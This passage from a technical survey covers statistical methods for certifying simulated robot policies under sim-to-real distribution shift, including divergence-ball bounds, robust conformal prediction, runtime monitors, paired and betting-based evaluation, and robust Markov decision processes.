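where F(x) is the probability that the cost is at most x. In terms of returns, the share of runs that fall below any given threshold may rise by at most α. For a fixed threshold, the robust limit is simply u + α. With 20 failures in 1,000 runs and α = 0.05, it is 7.9%.

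This measure covers some deployments that no KL ball can. Deployment B in the earlier table, with one zero return per thousand runs, has a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.001. The distance also stays the same under any change that does not affect the costs.

The weakness is that choosing α comes close to assuming the answer, because for a single threshold α is the largest rise in the failure rate that the designer is willing to allow for. Measured errors in friction or motor delay do not determine α directly. An engineer can convert them into a KL divergence with the chain rule, and then into a value of α with Pinsker's inequality, but the resulting limit is loose: ε = 0.05 gives α = √(0.05/2) = 0.158 and a limit of 18.7%, about twice the 9.6% from the exact bound. Vincent and colleagues suggest choosing α from past experience or estimating it from simulated and real runs.

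The formulas were tested on simulated robots in MuJoCo. Transitions there are deterministic, so the tests created a shift by changing the spread of the random starting states. For Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner, the tests computed an upper limit on a quantile of the cost. The limit held less often when the starting states varied more than in the original simulator, and more often when they varied less. In every case it held at least as often as the formula guaranteed. The guarantee was pessimistic when the spread shrank, because the formula penalizes a change in the cost distribution according to its size, even if the change helps overall.

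For Ant, a four-legged robot that fails if its torso leaves a given height range, they computed limits with α set to 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. Whenever the failure rate rose by no more than α, the limit held at least as often as intended. They estimated each true failure rate from 10,000 simulated runs and computed each limit 1,000 times, so the check is precise. But it tests only the statistics, because both environments were simulated and the robot's dynamics never changed.

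### Picking the best of several policies

Designers often compare several policies, such as copies saved at different stages of training, and deploy the one with the lowest limit. Vincent and colleagues illustrate the problem with this by imagining 100 identical policies, each tested on its own batch of simulations. Some batches contain fewer failures by chance, so choosing the lowest limit just selects the policy whose batch happened to have the fewest failures.

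With 20 policies and a 95% limit for each, the probability that all the limits hold is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the policies are equally good, the lowest limit holds only when all the others do, so the confidence in the chosen limit can be as low as 36%. The remedy is to allow each limit a smaller error probability,

1 − 0.95^(1/20) = 0.26%,

which statisticians call the Šidák correction. For 20 failures in 1,000 runs, this raises the simulated limit from 2.9% to 3.6% and the certificate at ε = 0.05 from 9.6% to 10.8%.

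After the correction, all 20 limits hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the designer may choose among the policies by any rule. Because each policy has its own trajectory divergence, the designer can enlarge each limit by that policy's radius and pick the policy with the lowest result. The Šidák formula requires independent batches. If the designer reuses the same random seeds for every policy, the slightly stricter Bonferroni correction applies, which divides 5% by the number of policies. The designer can also pick a policy from the first set of simulations and certify it with a fresh batch, which needs no correction because the new runs didn't influence the choice.

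Vincent and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simulated Shadow Hand, a robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom. They prepared 20 fixed sequences of actions for turning an egg, then simulated each one 30 times with random density and friction. For each sequence they computed an upper limit on the cost that 70% of runs stay within, allowing a 20% chance that the limit was too low. This limit is the 24th lowest of the 30 costs without the correction and the 27th lowest with it. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected limit for the selected sequence was too low more than 20% of the time, while the corrected limit stayed within the allowed 20%.

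### Robust conformal prediction

The binomial certificate starts from a threshold and gives a failure rate. Conformal prediction instead starts from a tolerated failure rate δ and uses simulated runs to find a bound that a new run will satisfy with probability at least 1 − δ.

Each run gets a score, with higher scores for worse results. Suppose first that the new run also comes from the simulator. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is no higher than the mth lowest of the n simulated scores with probability at least m/(n + 1). For δ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the 901st lowest score is high enough to bound the new score with probability at least 1 − δ.

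The robust version, from the work by Cauchois and colleagues described earlier, allows the new run to come from any distribution within an f-divergence ball around the simulator. The f-divergences include KL divergence and total variation distance. The method first finds the probability β with which a bound must hold in simulation to guarantee that it holds with probability at least 1 − δ in deployment. For a KL ball of radius ε, β comes from solving the two-outcome bound for the simulation probability. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, β is 96.9%. The method then takes the score whose rank is (n + 1)β, rounded up, which is 970 for 1,000 runs.

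If the score is the negative of the return, the run with the 970th lowest score has the 31st lowest return. At least 90% of deployed runs will therefore return that much or more. In the running example, the 31st lowest return in a batch with 20 failures is 420 points.

This 90% is an average over batches as well as over deployed runs. An unlucky batch can give a threshold that fewer than 90% of deployed runs reach, which is offset by batches whose thresholds more than 90% reach. To be 95% confident that the threshold from one batch is valid, the designer needs a lower one, such as the 22nd lowest return. Conformal prediction's weaker guarantee requires less data. At ε = 0.05, it needs at least 31 runs for δ = 0.1 and about 40,000 for δ = 0.01, roughly a third of what the binomial certificate needs when no run fails. The binomial certificate is usually more relevant for a designer who will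 certify one policy and install it in many places, because all the installations depend on the same batch.

### Monitors and reachable sets

Zhao and colleagues use robust conformal prediction to monitor a system while it runs. Partway through a trajectory, a neural network predicts the rest, and the monitor calculates how well the predicted trajectory would satisfy the specification. For completed simulated runs, the actual degree of satisfaction is also known, and the score is the predicted degree minus the actual one. Subtracting the conformal bound on this score from the predicted degree for a new run gives a lower bound on the actual degree, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If this lower bound is positive, the run will meet the specification with at least that probability.

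Like Noorani and colleagues, they assume a limit on the divergence between whole trajectory distributions, with the deployment distribution first. By the data-processing inequality, the same limit applies to the divergence between the score distributions. The argument doesn't require a Markov assumption or knowledge of the equations of motion.

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, make the same assumption but calculate a region that should contain the whole deployed trajectory. They train a deterministic neural network on simulated trajectories, compute every state it can reach from the permitted starting states, and widen the result by a conformal bound on the network's error. An engineer can then check whether the region includes any unsafe state.

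The choice of score determines how much shift such a method can tolerate. An earlier version bounded the error separately for each state variable and time step and divided δ among them. With six variables, 100 steps and δ = 0.05, each bound would be allowed a failure probability of only 0.008%. The total-variation radius has to be smaller than this, so the method would tolerate almost no shift. Hashemi and colleagues instead score each trajectory by its largest weighted error over all variables and steps. One bound then covers the whole trajectory, so the radius only has to be below 0.05. They also train the network to reduce a high quantile of its errors instead of the mean squared error, because a few large errors would otherwise widen the region everywhere.

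### Tests of the trajectory-level assumption

In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the monitor to groups of robots and test it on simulated drones. The table describes one of these tests and two from the 2023 paper. All three use total variation distance and δ = 0.2. The last two columns give the rank of the score that serves as the bound.

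| System | Change in deployment | Simulated scores | ε | Rank for no shift | Rank for ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 aircraft | noise in height rises from 3 to 3.5 feet | 2,000 | 0.142 | 1,601 | 1,885 |
| Franka robot arm | range of box positions moves by 1 cm on two axes | 1,500 | 0.051 | 1,201 | 1,278 |
| One drone in a swarm of five | reference speed falls from 6 to 5.9 | 500 | 0.172 | 401 | 487 |

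In each test, Zhao and colleagues repeated the calibration 50 times and checked how often the bound held on new runs. For the aircraft, only the robust bound reached the intended 80%. For the single drone, the robust bound's results were centred above 80%. They also monitored the communication links in swarms of 5, 7 and 10 drones, with ε = 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145. In the swarm of five, the ordinary conformal bound held less often than intended.

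In a further test with a target of 70% and ε = 0.217, they tried three kinds of neural network as the predictor. The bound held in 78%, 69% and 87% of 100 test runs. The 69% is consistent with the target, since with 100 runs the observed share has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. The 87% came from the least accurate predictor, whose errors varied so much that the bound gave little information about individual runs. Two variants that also identify which part of the specification might fail held in every test run, so they were much more cautious than the target required.

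The simulator produced the "deployed" runs in all of these tests. The researchers computed scores for runs from both environments, estimated the two score distributions, and used the distance between them as ε. By the data-processing inequality, this distance can be much smaller than the distance between trajectory distributions in the assumption.

The aircraft experiment adds independent Gaussian noise to a single recorded flight, so the trajectory divergence follows from the formula for Gaussian transitions. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 3 to 3.5 feet produces a divergence of 0.026 nats per time step, or 2.8 nats over the 106 steps of the specification. The total variation distance between the trajectory distributions is about 0.74, more than five times the value of ε in the test. With δ = 0.2, a radius of 0.74 would give no finite bound.

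The arm shows a similar gap. Moving the range of starting positions by 1 cm along two 20 cm axes gives a total variation distance of 0.0975 in the starting positions alone, nearly twice the 0.051 estimated from the scores. The KL divergence is infinite, because some of the deployed boxes start in positions that never occur in simulation.

The monitors could still succeed because a bound on the score needs only a limit on the shift in the score. The tests therefore support the correction for a known shift in scores, but they don't show that a limit on trajectory divergence would have given a useful bound, and for the aircraft it would not have. A score-level radius is smaller, but estimating it requires runs from the deployed system, which a designer doesn't have when certifying a policy before its first deployment.

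## Setting the radius and checking it against real runs

A designer chooses ξ and can estimate the simulated failure rate as precisely as computing time allows. The radius ε is harder to justify, because it limits the difference between the simulator and a system that nobody has fully observed. It also affects the result greatly. In the running example, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the limit on deployed failures from 4.3% to 10.9%. Because ε is an input to the definition, the evidence for its value has to come from elsewhere.

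### Ways to choose a radius

An engineer can measure real transitions, fit a noise model to them and add up the divergences with the chain rule. The earlier Gaussian example is close to the easiest case. Suppose the noise has a known standard deviation of 1 mm in both environments, and the real cube's mean position after a push differs from the simulated one by the same unknown offset everywhere. The engineer estimates the offset from m real pushes. Even if the true offset is zero, estimation error adds an average of 1/(2m) nats per step to the measured divergence. With 100 pushes, that comes to 1 nat over a 200-step episode, as much as a real offset of 0.1 mm would add. Showing with 95% confidence that the divergence over the episode is at most 0.05 nats takes about 7,700 pushes, even if the measured offset is exactly zero.

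The fitted model can also have the wrong shape. Suppose one real push in 1,000 jams and leaves the cube about 20 mm from the predicted position. A simulator with 1 mm of Gaussian noise makes this so improbable that jams alone add about 0.19 nats per push to the KL divergence, or 38 nats over 200 pushes. If the engineer samples 100 pushes, there is a 90% chance that none will jam and the Gaussian fit will look correct.

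Density-ratio estimation avoids choosing a noise model. The engineer trains a classifier to distinguish real trajectories from simulated ones, using equal numbers of each. An ideal classifier's odds that a trajectory is real equal ρ̂(τ)/ρ(τ), so the average log odds over fresh real trajectories estimates the divergence. An imperfect classifier can miss differences, however. The duality behind the exponential criterion holds for any function f of the trajectory, not just βR, and gives

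D(ρ̂, ρ) ≥ E_ρ̂[f] − log E_ρ[exp(f)],

with equality if f is the true log ratio. A learned f therefore gives a lower bound on the divergence, up to sampling error, but a certificate needs an upper bound.

An engineer without real data can run a stress test by changing the simulator's friction, mass or motor delay and setting ε to the largest resulting divergence. This test covers only the changes the engineer tries, and in a deterministic simulator most of them make the divergence infinite. A more modest option is to report how much change the policy can tolerate. If at most 10% of runs may fail, the policy in the running example tolerates a divergence of 0.084 nats. For 200 pushes with 1 mm of noise, that corresponds to a constant offset of 0.029 mm. It is still unknown whether the real robot is that close to the simulator.

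### Real runs can refute a radius

Every deployment in the ball satisfies the two-outcome bound from the section on the probability of good performance, so a high enough failure rate in reality rules out a small ε. Suppose 6 of 30 real runs fail. Taken at face value, a 20% failure rate implies a divergence of at least

0.2 log(0.2/0.02) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.98) = 0.298 nats.

The six failures in thirty runs could be partly due to bad luck. To allow for this, the engineer replaces the observed 20% with the lower Clopper–Pearson limit, the failure rate at which six or more failures would have a 5% probability. That limit is 9.1%, and its KL divergence from the simulated 2% is 0.069 nats. The runs therefore rule out every radius below 0.069 nats with 95% confidence. The table repeats the calculation for other counts.

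| Failures in 30 real runs | Divergence at the observed rate | Lower 95% limit on the failure rate | Radii refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.084 | 2.8% | below 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.298 | 9.1% | below 0.069 |
| 9 | 0.577 | 16.6% | below 0.217 |

Three failures, five times the simulated rate, refute almost nothing.

The table's figures hold only if the simulated failure rate is exactly 2%. If that rate comes from 20 failures in 1,000 simulated runs, the true rate could be as high as 2.9%, and six real failures then refute only radii below 0.044. With 200 failures in 10,000 simulated runs, they refute radii below 0.061. Confidence in each of these two radii is at least 90%, since the upper limit on the simulated rate and the lower limit on the real rate each have a 5% chance of being wrong.

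The cube-pushing robot in Shcherba and colleagues' experiment failed in 8 of 1,000 simulated episodes and 6 of 25 real ones. These rates imply a KL divergence of at least 0.61 nats between the real and simulated trajectory distributions, or at least 0.13 after allowing for sampling error in both rates. Some of this divergence came from the camera, but whatever the cause, a certificate with ε = 0.05 would have relied on the false assumption that the divergence was at most 0.05.

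Besides failures, any measurement chosen in advance, such as an episode's length or the cube's final angle, can be used to check the radius. Discarding information cannot increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the measurement's distributions is a lower bound on the divergence between the trajectory distributions. If a policy still succeeds but takes three times as long, its episode lengths can show that the radius is too small even when its success rate does not.

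### Why they cannot confirm one

If instead all 30 real runs succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. That rate is 0.076 nats from the simulated rate, which is more than 0.05, so the runs do not establish ε = 0.05 even for the verdicts alone.

More runs would tighten that limit, but would not bound the divergence between the trajectory distributions. If a motor burns out once in 1,000 real runs and never in simulation, the divergence is infinite, yet there is a 97% chance that 30 real runs will include no burnout. However many runs an engineer observes, an event too rare to have appeared could make the divergence infinite. An upper bound therefore requires an assumption about the unobserved runs, such as that the noise is Gaussian.

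### A test in which the shift was too large

Robust conformal prediction, which Zhao and colleagues use to monitor a running system, also needs a radius. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) compared this radius with the shifts they measured in two simulated tasks. In one, a small car drives around a square of hallways using 21 laser distance readings. They removed three or five readings or added noise to them. In the other, a race car shares a track with one other vehicle during training and up to five during testing.

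They measured shift by the total variation distance between the monitor's error scores in calibration and in use. They wanted the monitor's bound to hold 90% of the time, which requires a radius below 0.1. The amount of calibration data reduced the largest usable radius further, to 0.08 for the small car and 0.03 for the race car. The table shows the unchanged conditions and some of the changed ones.

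| Condition | Permitted ε | Estimated shift | How often the ordinary bound held | How often the robust bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, unchanged | 0.08 | 0.142 | 92% | 41% |
| Five readings missing | 0.08 | 0.209 | 88% | 37% |
| Strongest noise | 0.08 | 0.243 | 72% | 37% |
| Race car, unchanged | 0.03 | 0.159 | 83% | 52% |
| Up to five other vehicles | 0.03 | 0.454 | 64% | 39% |

The estimated shift exceeded 0.1 in all ten tested conditions, including the unchanged ones, so no permitted radius would have been large enough. Sampling error may explain part of the result for the unchanged conditions, since small samples from the same distribution can look quite different. The stated data split leaves about 61 trajectories for calibrating the small car's monitor and about 10 for the race car's.

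The last column is hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues attribute the robust method's low coverage to the excessive shift, but shift cannot explain why the robust method did worse than the ordinary one. With the same calibration scores, the robust bound uses a score of equal or higher rank, so it should hold at least as often. Lin and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, which may come from the implementation. The ordinary method's decline from 92% to 72% and from 83% to 64% is better evidence that shifts of this size matter.

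Their preferred method, adaptive conformal prediction, needs no radius. It adjusts the permitted error rate δ_t after every prediction:

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + 0.005 (0.1 − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the latest bound failed and 0 if it held. A run of failures lowers δ_t and makes the next bounds more cautious. Over T steps, the average error rate differs from 10% by at most 181/T, whatever the distribution does. That is a long-run guarantee, since 200 steps allow any error rate at all and coming within 5 percentage points takes about 3,600.

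Lin and colleagues combined this with extra prediction models trained on the cases where the original model had large errors. With five readings missing, the combined monitor warned of 94% of safety violations, compared with 45% for the robust method, but more of its alarms were false (24% compared with 13%). It learns from outcomes as the system runs, so it cannot be used to approve a policy before deployment.

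Another of their experiments shows that a large shift can be harmless. They varied gravity, pole length and pole mass in Cart-Pole. For many settings, the trajectories became very unlikely under the training distribution, but the controller still kept the pole up. An engineer relying on an accurate measurement of trajectory divergence could therefore reject a policy that works.

### Do real runs make the radius unnecessary?

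An engineer with enough real runs to learn something useful about ε could use those runs to certify the policy directly. In the running example, ε = 0.05 limits the failure rate to 7.8%. Thirty-seven real runs without a failure establish the same limit at 95% confidence, without a simulator or a radius. Establishing ε = 0.05 in the Gaussian example takes 7,700 pushes, or about 38 episodes, so measuring the radius saves no real runs, even under assumptions that favour it.

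A measured gap can be reused across policies. A laboratory could measure its robot's transitions once, whereas it would have to repeat direct certification for every new policy.

The engineer can reuse the measured error in each transition for a later policy, but not the radius, because the radius also depends on how often the policy visits each state. A limit on the error of every transition would cover every policy, as in Lu and Yi's bound. Establishing that limit requires measurements wherever a future policy might go, and training in the simulator tends to lead a policy to states where the simulator's errors increase its reward. Reuse is therefore most plausible for small revisions of a policy that keep the robot in states where the engineer has already measured the error.

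Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, give evidence that the gap can change even when the simulator doesn't. They write that it varies with the task, the scoring, the policy and the range of conditions. Across four initial object positions, their robot arm's real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59. Leaving out one position, with the same policy and simulator, reduced the correlation to about −0.05.

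### Gaps measured state by state

Some control researchers measure the error separately for each state and action. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, define a function γ(x, u) that gives an upper bound on the distance between two models' next states when both start in state x with action u. They compare the models on a grid of states and actions, then train a neural network to stay above the measured differences. An added margin, based on how quickly the network and the differences can change, covers the points between grid points. The guarantee therefore relies on accurate estimates of those rates.

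This allowance can be large. For a wheeled robot, the network's bound was at most 0.11 at the grid points, and the formula adds about 0.2. The total is about as large as the robot's maximum movement along each axis in one step, which is 0.3.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, extend the idea to simulators with random transitions. A controller designed without accounting for the randomness crashed a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in 44 of 1,000 runs. One designed with the new gap function had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point. The formal guarantee holds with 95.95% confidence but covers only the expected trajectory, so individual runs could still collide. For example, if half the runs hit an obstacle on the left and half hit one on the right, the average path may pass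 safely between the two.

In both papers, the gap is between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator that stands in for reality. The simulator can start in any state on the grid and, for the TurtleBot, repeat each action 1,000 times. A physical robot can't easily do either, and Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements with real data to future work. If such measurements existed, the earlier formula for Gaussian noise could convert γ into nats per step.

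### Pairing simulated and real trials

Badithela and colleagues avoid assuming a radius by using a few real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, recreates each real trial in simulation, with the same object in the same position. It estimates the simulator's bias from the average difference between the paired scores, then adds that difference to the average score over all simulated trials.

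Suppose a policy succeeds in 98% of its simulated trials. In 30 pairs of simulated and real runs, it succeeds 29 times in simulation and 24 times in reality. Subtracting this gap of 16.7 percentage points from 98% gives a corrected estimate of 81.3%. Scoring each run as 1 if its return exceeds ξ and 0 otherwise would make the result an estimate of the probability of good performance.

Running more simulations can remove most of the sampling error in the simulated average, but not the error in the correction, which depends on the number of real trials and how much the paired differences vary. Pairing helps only if these differences vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores have the same variance, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them.

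In the hardware tests, a robot arm picked up toy kitchen items and placed them in a container. For a policy trained on one object and tested on many, the correlation was 0.72. With 60 real objects and 700 additional simulated ones, SureSim's 90% confidence interval for the mean score had an average width of 0.16, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Badithela and colleagues report that this took over 25% fewer hardware trials than reaching the same width with real trials alone. For π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, the reduction was over 20% when the correlation was 0.59. There was no reduction at a correlation of −0.05.

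The guarantee assumes that the real and simulated trials sample the same range of conditions. In these tests, the 700 additional objects came from a different collection, filtered to resemble the real ones. If the additional objects were easier to grasp than the real ones, the paired trials would not correct for that.

### Betting on the real outcome

Chen and Weng's method does not require matched trials, which they point out can be impractical or impossible to arrange. It uses simulators to decide how to bet on real outcomes, and only the real outcomes count as evidence.

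We can test a candidate value μ for the mean score by imagining a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1. Before each real run, the gambler picks a stake λ. After a score of y between 0 and 1, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(y − μ). If μ is the true mean, the bet is fair, and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. We therefore rule out any μ for which the wealth reaches 20, and the certificate is the interval spanned by the remaining candidates.

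For example, suppose the candidate success rate is 60%. With a stake of 1, each good run multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and each failure multiplies it by 0.4. Nine good runs in a row bring the wealth to 20.7, which rules out 60%. A stake close to 1/0.6 would need only six good runs, but a single failure would wipe out nearly all the wealth. Simulators can help choose between these stakes. If they predict a success rate of 98%, the larger stake makes sense.

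The method keeps a bank of simulators, each summarised by the mean and variance of its scores, and gives more weight to those that have predicted the real scores well so far. Because the gambler sets the stake before seeing the outcome, the certificate is valid even if the simulators are bad, though bad simulators make the interval wider. The engineer may also check after every run and stop at any time, which would invalidate the binomial certificate. The real runs must be independent and come from the same distribution, an assumption that fails if the cube wears down during testing.

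Chen and Weng tested the method on synthetic data and on measurements from a humanoid robot following commands, a mobile manipulator locating targets, and a four-legged robot hit by a pendulum. The intervals were 51.6% narrower than those of the comparison methods, with a reported spread of ±16 points. They were 32.26% ± 8% narrower with at most 30 real runs, and 10% ± 3% narrower with at most 10. The comparison leaves out SureSim, so it does not show whether this method is better than SureSim. It also excludes the t-test, whose intervals were sometimes narrower but do not guarantee their stated confidence for such data. With a deliberately biased bank, the intervals were on average 22.9% ± 60% narrower, so in some cases the bank probably made them wider.

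Many of the "simulators" in these tests were synthetic distributions with no model of the robot. For the humanoid, three variants of a physics simulation performed about as well as much larger synthetic banks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a reasonable range of guesses for the mean and variance, which an engineer could supply without an accurate simulator.

SureSim and betting both certify performance under the conditions of the real trials. A (ξ, δ, ε) guarantee also covers environments the robot has not encountered, provided they lie in the ball. An engineer who expects the table to be replaced next year must still assume something about how different the new one will be.

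### Distances that remain finite

With a deterministic simulator, KL divergence cannot express such an assumption, because almost any change in the transitions makes it infinite. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) instead uses optimal transport cost, the lowest average cost of moving probability to turn one distribution into the other. The cost of moving probability between two states can be the distance between them, which gives the Wasserstein distance, or 1 whenever they differ, which gives total variation. Both allow outcomes that the simulator rules out.

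The table compares these measures for two changes. In the first, a deterministic simulator's prediction for a push is off by 0.1 mm. In the second, which is deployment B from the earlier table, one run in 1,000 returns 0 points instead of 100.

| Measure | Push off by 0.1 mm | Rare return of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.001 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.1 mm | 0.1 points |

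Total variation works well for the rare failure, but for the small offset it is 1, its maximum. The resulting bound is useless because it allows the failure rate to rise by 100 percentage points. Wasserstein distance is small in both cases because it depends on how far the outcome moves.

Its disadvantage is that a distance in millimetres does not limit the failure rate unless the engineer knows how the return depends on position. Contact makes this dependence abrupt, so an extra 0.1 mm may change nothing or may tip the cube off the table. A state-by-state gap function has the same difficulty, and the engineer also has to work out how errors build up over an episode.

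If the distance applies to returns directly, the calculation is simple. Suppose the distribution of returns in the running example may move by a Wasserstein distance of 1 point. The smallest change that turns a success into a failure lowers a run's return by 20 points, from 420 to 400. A distance of 1 point allows this change in 5% of runs, so the failure rate can rise from 2% to 7%. However, choosing the radius then comes close to assuming the answer, as it does with Vincent and colleagues' distance between cost distributions.

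Queeney and colleagues also define the cost using percentage differences. For each coordinate of the state, they divide the real change by the simulated change, subtract 1 and square the result, then average over the coordinates. If the cube moves 9 mm in reality and 10 mm in simulation, the squared value for that coordinate is 0.01. An engineer who believes the simulated movements are accurate to within 10% can express this directly as a radius, which would be difficult in nats.

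## How the trajectory ball relates to robust Markov decision processes

An engineer who trusts every simulated movement to within 10% has a limit on the error in each transition rather than in whole runs. Most research on robust reinforcement learning starts from such limits. Its standard model is the robust MDP, in which the transition probabilities can be any member of a given set and a policy is scored by its mean return under the worst member. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, trace the idea to the 1970s and credit the first efficient algorithms to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005).

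KL divergence can define the set here too. For every state s and action a, the deployed next-state distribution must satisfy

D( P̂(· | s, a), P(· | s, a) ) ≤ κ,

where κ is a radius for single transitions. The resulting per-step set is rectangular, which means that an adversary can choose the worst distribution for one state and action without restricting the choice for any other.

### The robust Bellman equation

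In an ordinary MDP, the Bellman equation expresses the mean return from a state through the mean returns from the states that can follow it. In a robust MDP, let V(s) be the lowest mean return that a fixed policy π can get from state s when an adversary picks the transition probabilities from the per-step set. Then

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ min_q Σ_s′ q(s′) V(s′) ],

where q ranges over all next-state distributions within κ nats of P(· | s, a). Rectangularity justifies taking a separate minimum for each state and action. If the only unknown were one friction coefficient for the whole table, the friction that does the most harm in one state might do little in another, and the adversary would have to compromise. With a rectangular set, it never has to.

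To solve the equation, one can start from V = 0 and repeatedly apply its right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so 1,000 passes at γ = 0.99 shrink it by a factor of more than 20,000. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives the equation for the best policy. For this kind of set, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

The minimum over q has as many unknowns as there are next states, but the duality behind the exponential criterion reduces it to a search over one number:

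min_q Σ q(s′) V(s′) = max over λ > 0 of { −λ log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−V(s′)/λ) − λκ }.

This is the earlier bound J_β − ε/|β| applied to a single transition, with λ = 1/|β|, the value of the next state replacing the return, and κ replacing ε. Suppose a push leads to a state worth 500 points with probability 0.98 and to one worth 100 with probability 0.02, for a mean of 492. With κ = 0.01, the best λ is about 511 and the lowest mean is 482.9, which the adversary reaches by raising the probability of the bad state to 4.3%.

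Solving many such problems adds little computing time. *Robust φ-Divergence MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2022) gives a method for KL sets in which one pass over all states is slower than an ordinary Bellman update by only a logarithmic factor.

The worst-case transitions can change which policy is best. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024) uses a small grid on which an agent must get past a cliff and sometimes slips sideways. The best policy for the simulated slips takes the agent along the edge, while the best policy for the worst-case slips tends to keep it away from the edge.

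### How the two formulations differ

| | Robust MDP | Trajectory ball |
|---|---|---|
| What can change | next-state probabilities, by up to κ nats for each state and action | initial states and transitions, by up to ε nats in total per run on average |
| Does the set depend on the policy? | no | yes, through the states it visits |
| Usual target | lowest mean return | probability of a return above ξ |
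| What one can compute | the best policy, if the states are few and P is known | a certificate for a given policy, from simulated returns |

The robust MDP holds the policy's action probabilities fixed, so its adversary cannot make unlucky actions more likely, as the trajectory bound allows.

Each policy has its own trajectory ball, but all policies in a robust MDP face the same set of environments, so "the best policy" has a clear meaning there. The shared set means κ must cover the largest error in any state that some policy might visit. For the worn cube, where a push on a corner differs from simulation by 0.154 nats, a uniform κ must be at least 0.154, which adds up to 15.4 nats over 100 steps. Wang, Gadot and colleagues let the radius differ between state–action pairs, so an engineer who knows where the simulator is wrong can use a smaller radius elsewhere.

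Like the earlier step-by-step certificate, the robust Bellman equation is impractical for a robot arm with continuous joint positions, so practical methods approximate it. The trajectory certificate avoids this calculation, but it applies to a fixed policy and does not find a better one.

### A per-step set fits inside a trajectory ball

Suppose an episode has at most H transitions and that deployment starts from the same initial-state distribution as simulation. If the deployed transitions belong to the per-step set, each of the H transition terms in the chain rule is at most κ, so the trajectory divergence is at most Hκ. This bound holds for every policy, whichever states it visits. If the initial-state distribution can also change by up to κ₀ nats, the bound becomes κ₀ + Hκ.

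A certificate for a trajectory ball of radius Hκ therefore covers the per-step set. Suppose the policy in the running example takes 100 steps and every transition is accurate to within κ = 0.0005 nats. Then the trajectory divergence is at most 0.05 nats, so the mean return is at least 461.9 points and at most 7.8% of runs fail. The engineer can compute both bounds from simulated returns without solving a robust Bellman equation.

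### The trajectory budget can go to a single step

The converse fails because a trajectory ball limits only the total divergence. Suppose the robot carries the cube for 100 steps, and success depends on one of them, a handover that fails 2% of the time in simulation. A per-step radius of κ = 0.01 allows the handover to fail up to 4.3% of the time. The trajectory ball that contains this per-step set has a radius of 100 × 0.01 = 1 nat. It also contains an environment in which the other 99 steps work exactly as simulated and the handover fails 43% of the time. The handover then accounts for the entire 1 nat of divergence, which is 100 times what the per-step set allows for one transition.

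The difference is even larger for rarely visited states. At ε = 0.05, if one deployed run in 100 visits a state, and visits it only once, the transition probabilities there can have a KL divergence of 5 nats from the simulated ones.

The two limits are much closer if the risk is spread over the episode. Suppose the robot has the same probability of dropping the cube at each of the 100 steps, and a drop ends the episode. For 2% of simulated episodes to fail, that probability must be about 0.02%. With κ = 0.01, the adversary can raise it to 0.46%, and then 37% of episodes fail.

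| Where the simulated risk of 2% lies | Failure limit, per-step set with κ = 0.01 | Failure limit, trajectory ball with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| in one step | 4.3% | 43% |
| spread evenly over 100 steps | 37% | 43% |

The trajectory ball gives the same limit in both rows because its formula depends only on the overall failure rate. The per-step limit differs almost ninefold between them.

For small radii, the effect on the mean has a simple formula. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, apply Lam's expansion to the robust Bellman equation and replace the minimum over q by

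E[V(s′)] − √(2κ · Var(V(s′))),

with the mean and variance taken over simulated next states. Each step thus costs the policy a loss proportional to the standard deviation of the next state's value. Now suppose the policy is deterministic and the start is fixed, so that all the variance of the return comes from transitions. The variance is the sum of the contributions v₁, …, v_H of the individual steps. If, for simplicity, each contribution is the same in every state the policy might be in at that step, the total losses are roughly

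√(2κ) · (√v₁ + … + √v_H) for the per-step set, and √(2Hκ) · √(v₁ + … + v_H) for the trajectory ball.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the loss for the per-step set is never larger than the loss for the trajectory ball. The two are equal when every step contributes the same variance, and the trajectory ball's loss is √H times as large when all the variance comes from one step. With the running example's standard deviation of 59.2 points, H = 100 and κ = 0.0005, the estimated loss for the trajectory ball is 18.7 points. For the per-step set, it is also 18.7 points if the variance is spread evenly across the steps, but 1.9 points if it all comes from one step.

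Wang and Zhang prove that the error of their approximation shrinks in proportion to κ, but the proof requires γ(1 + √(2κ)) < 1. At γ = 0.99, κ must be below about 0.00005. They report that the method often works for much larger values of κ.

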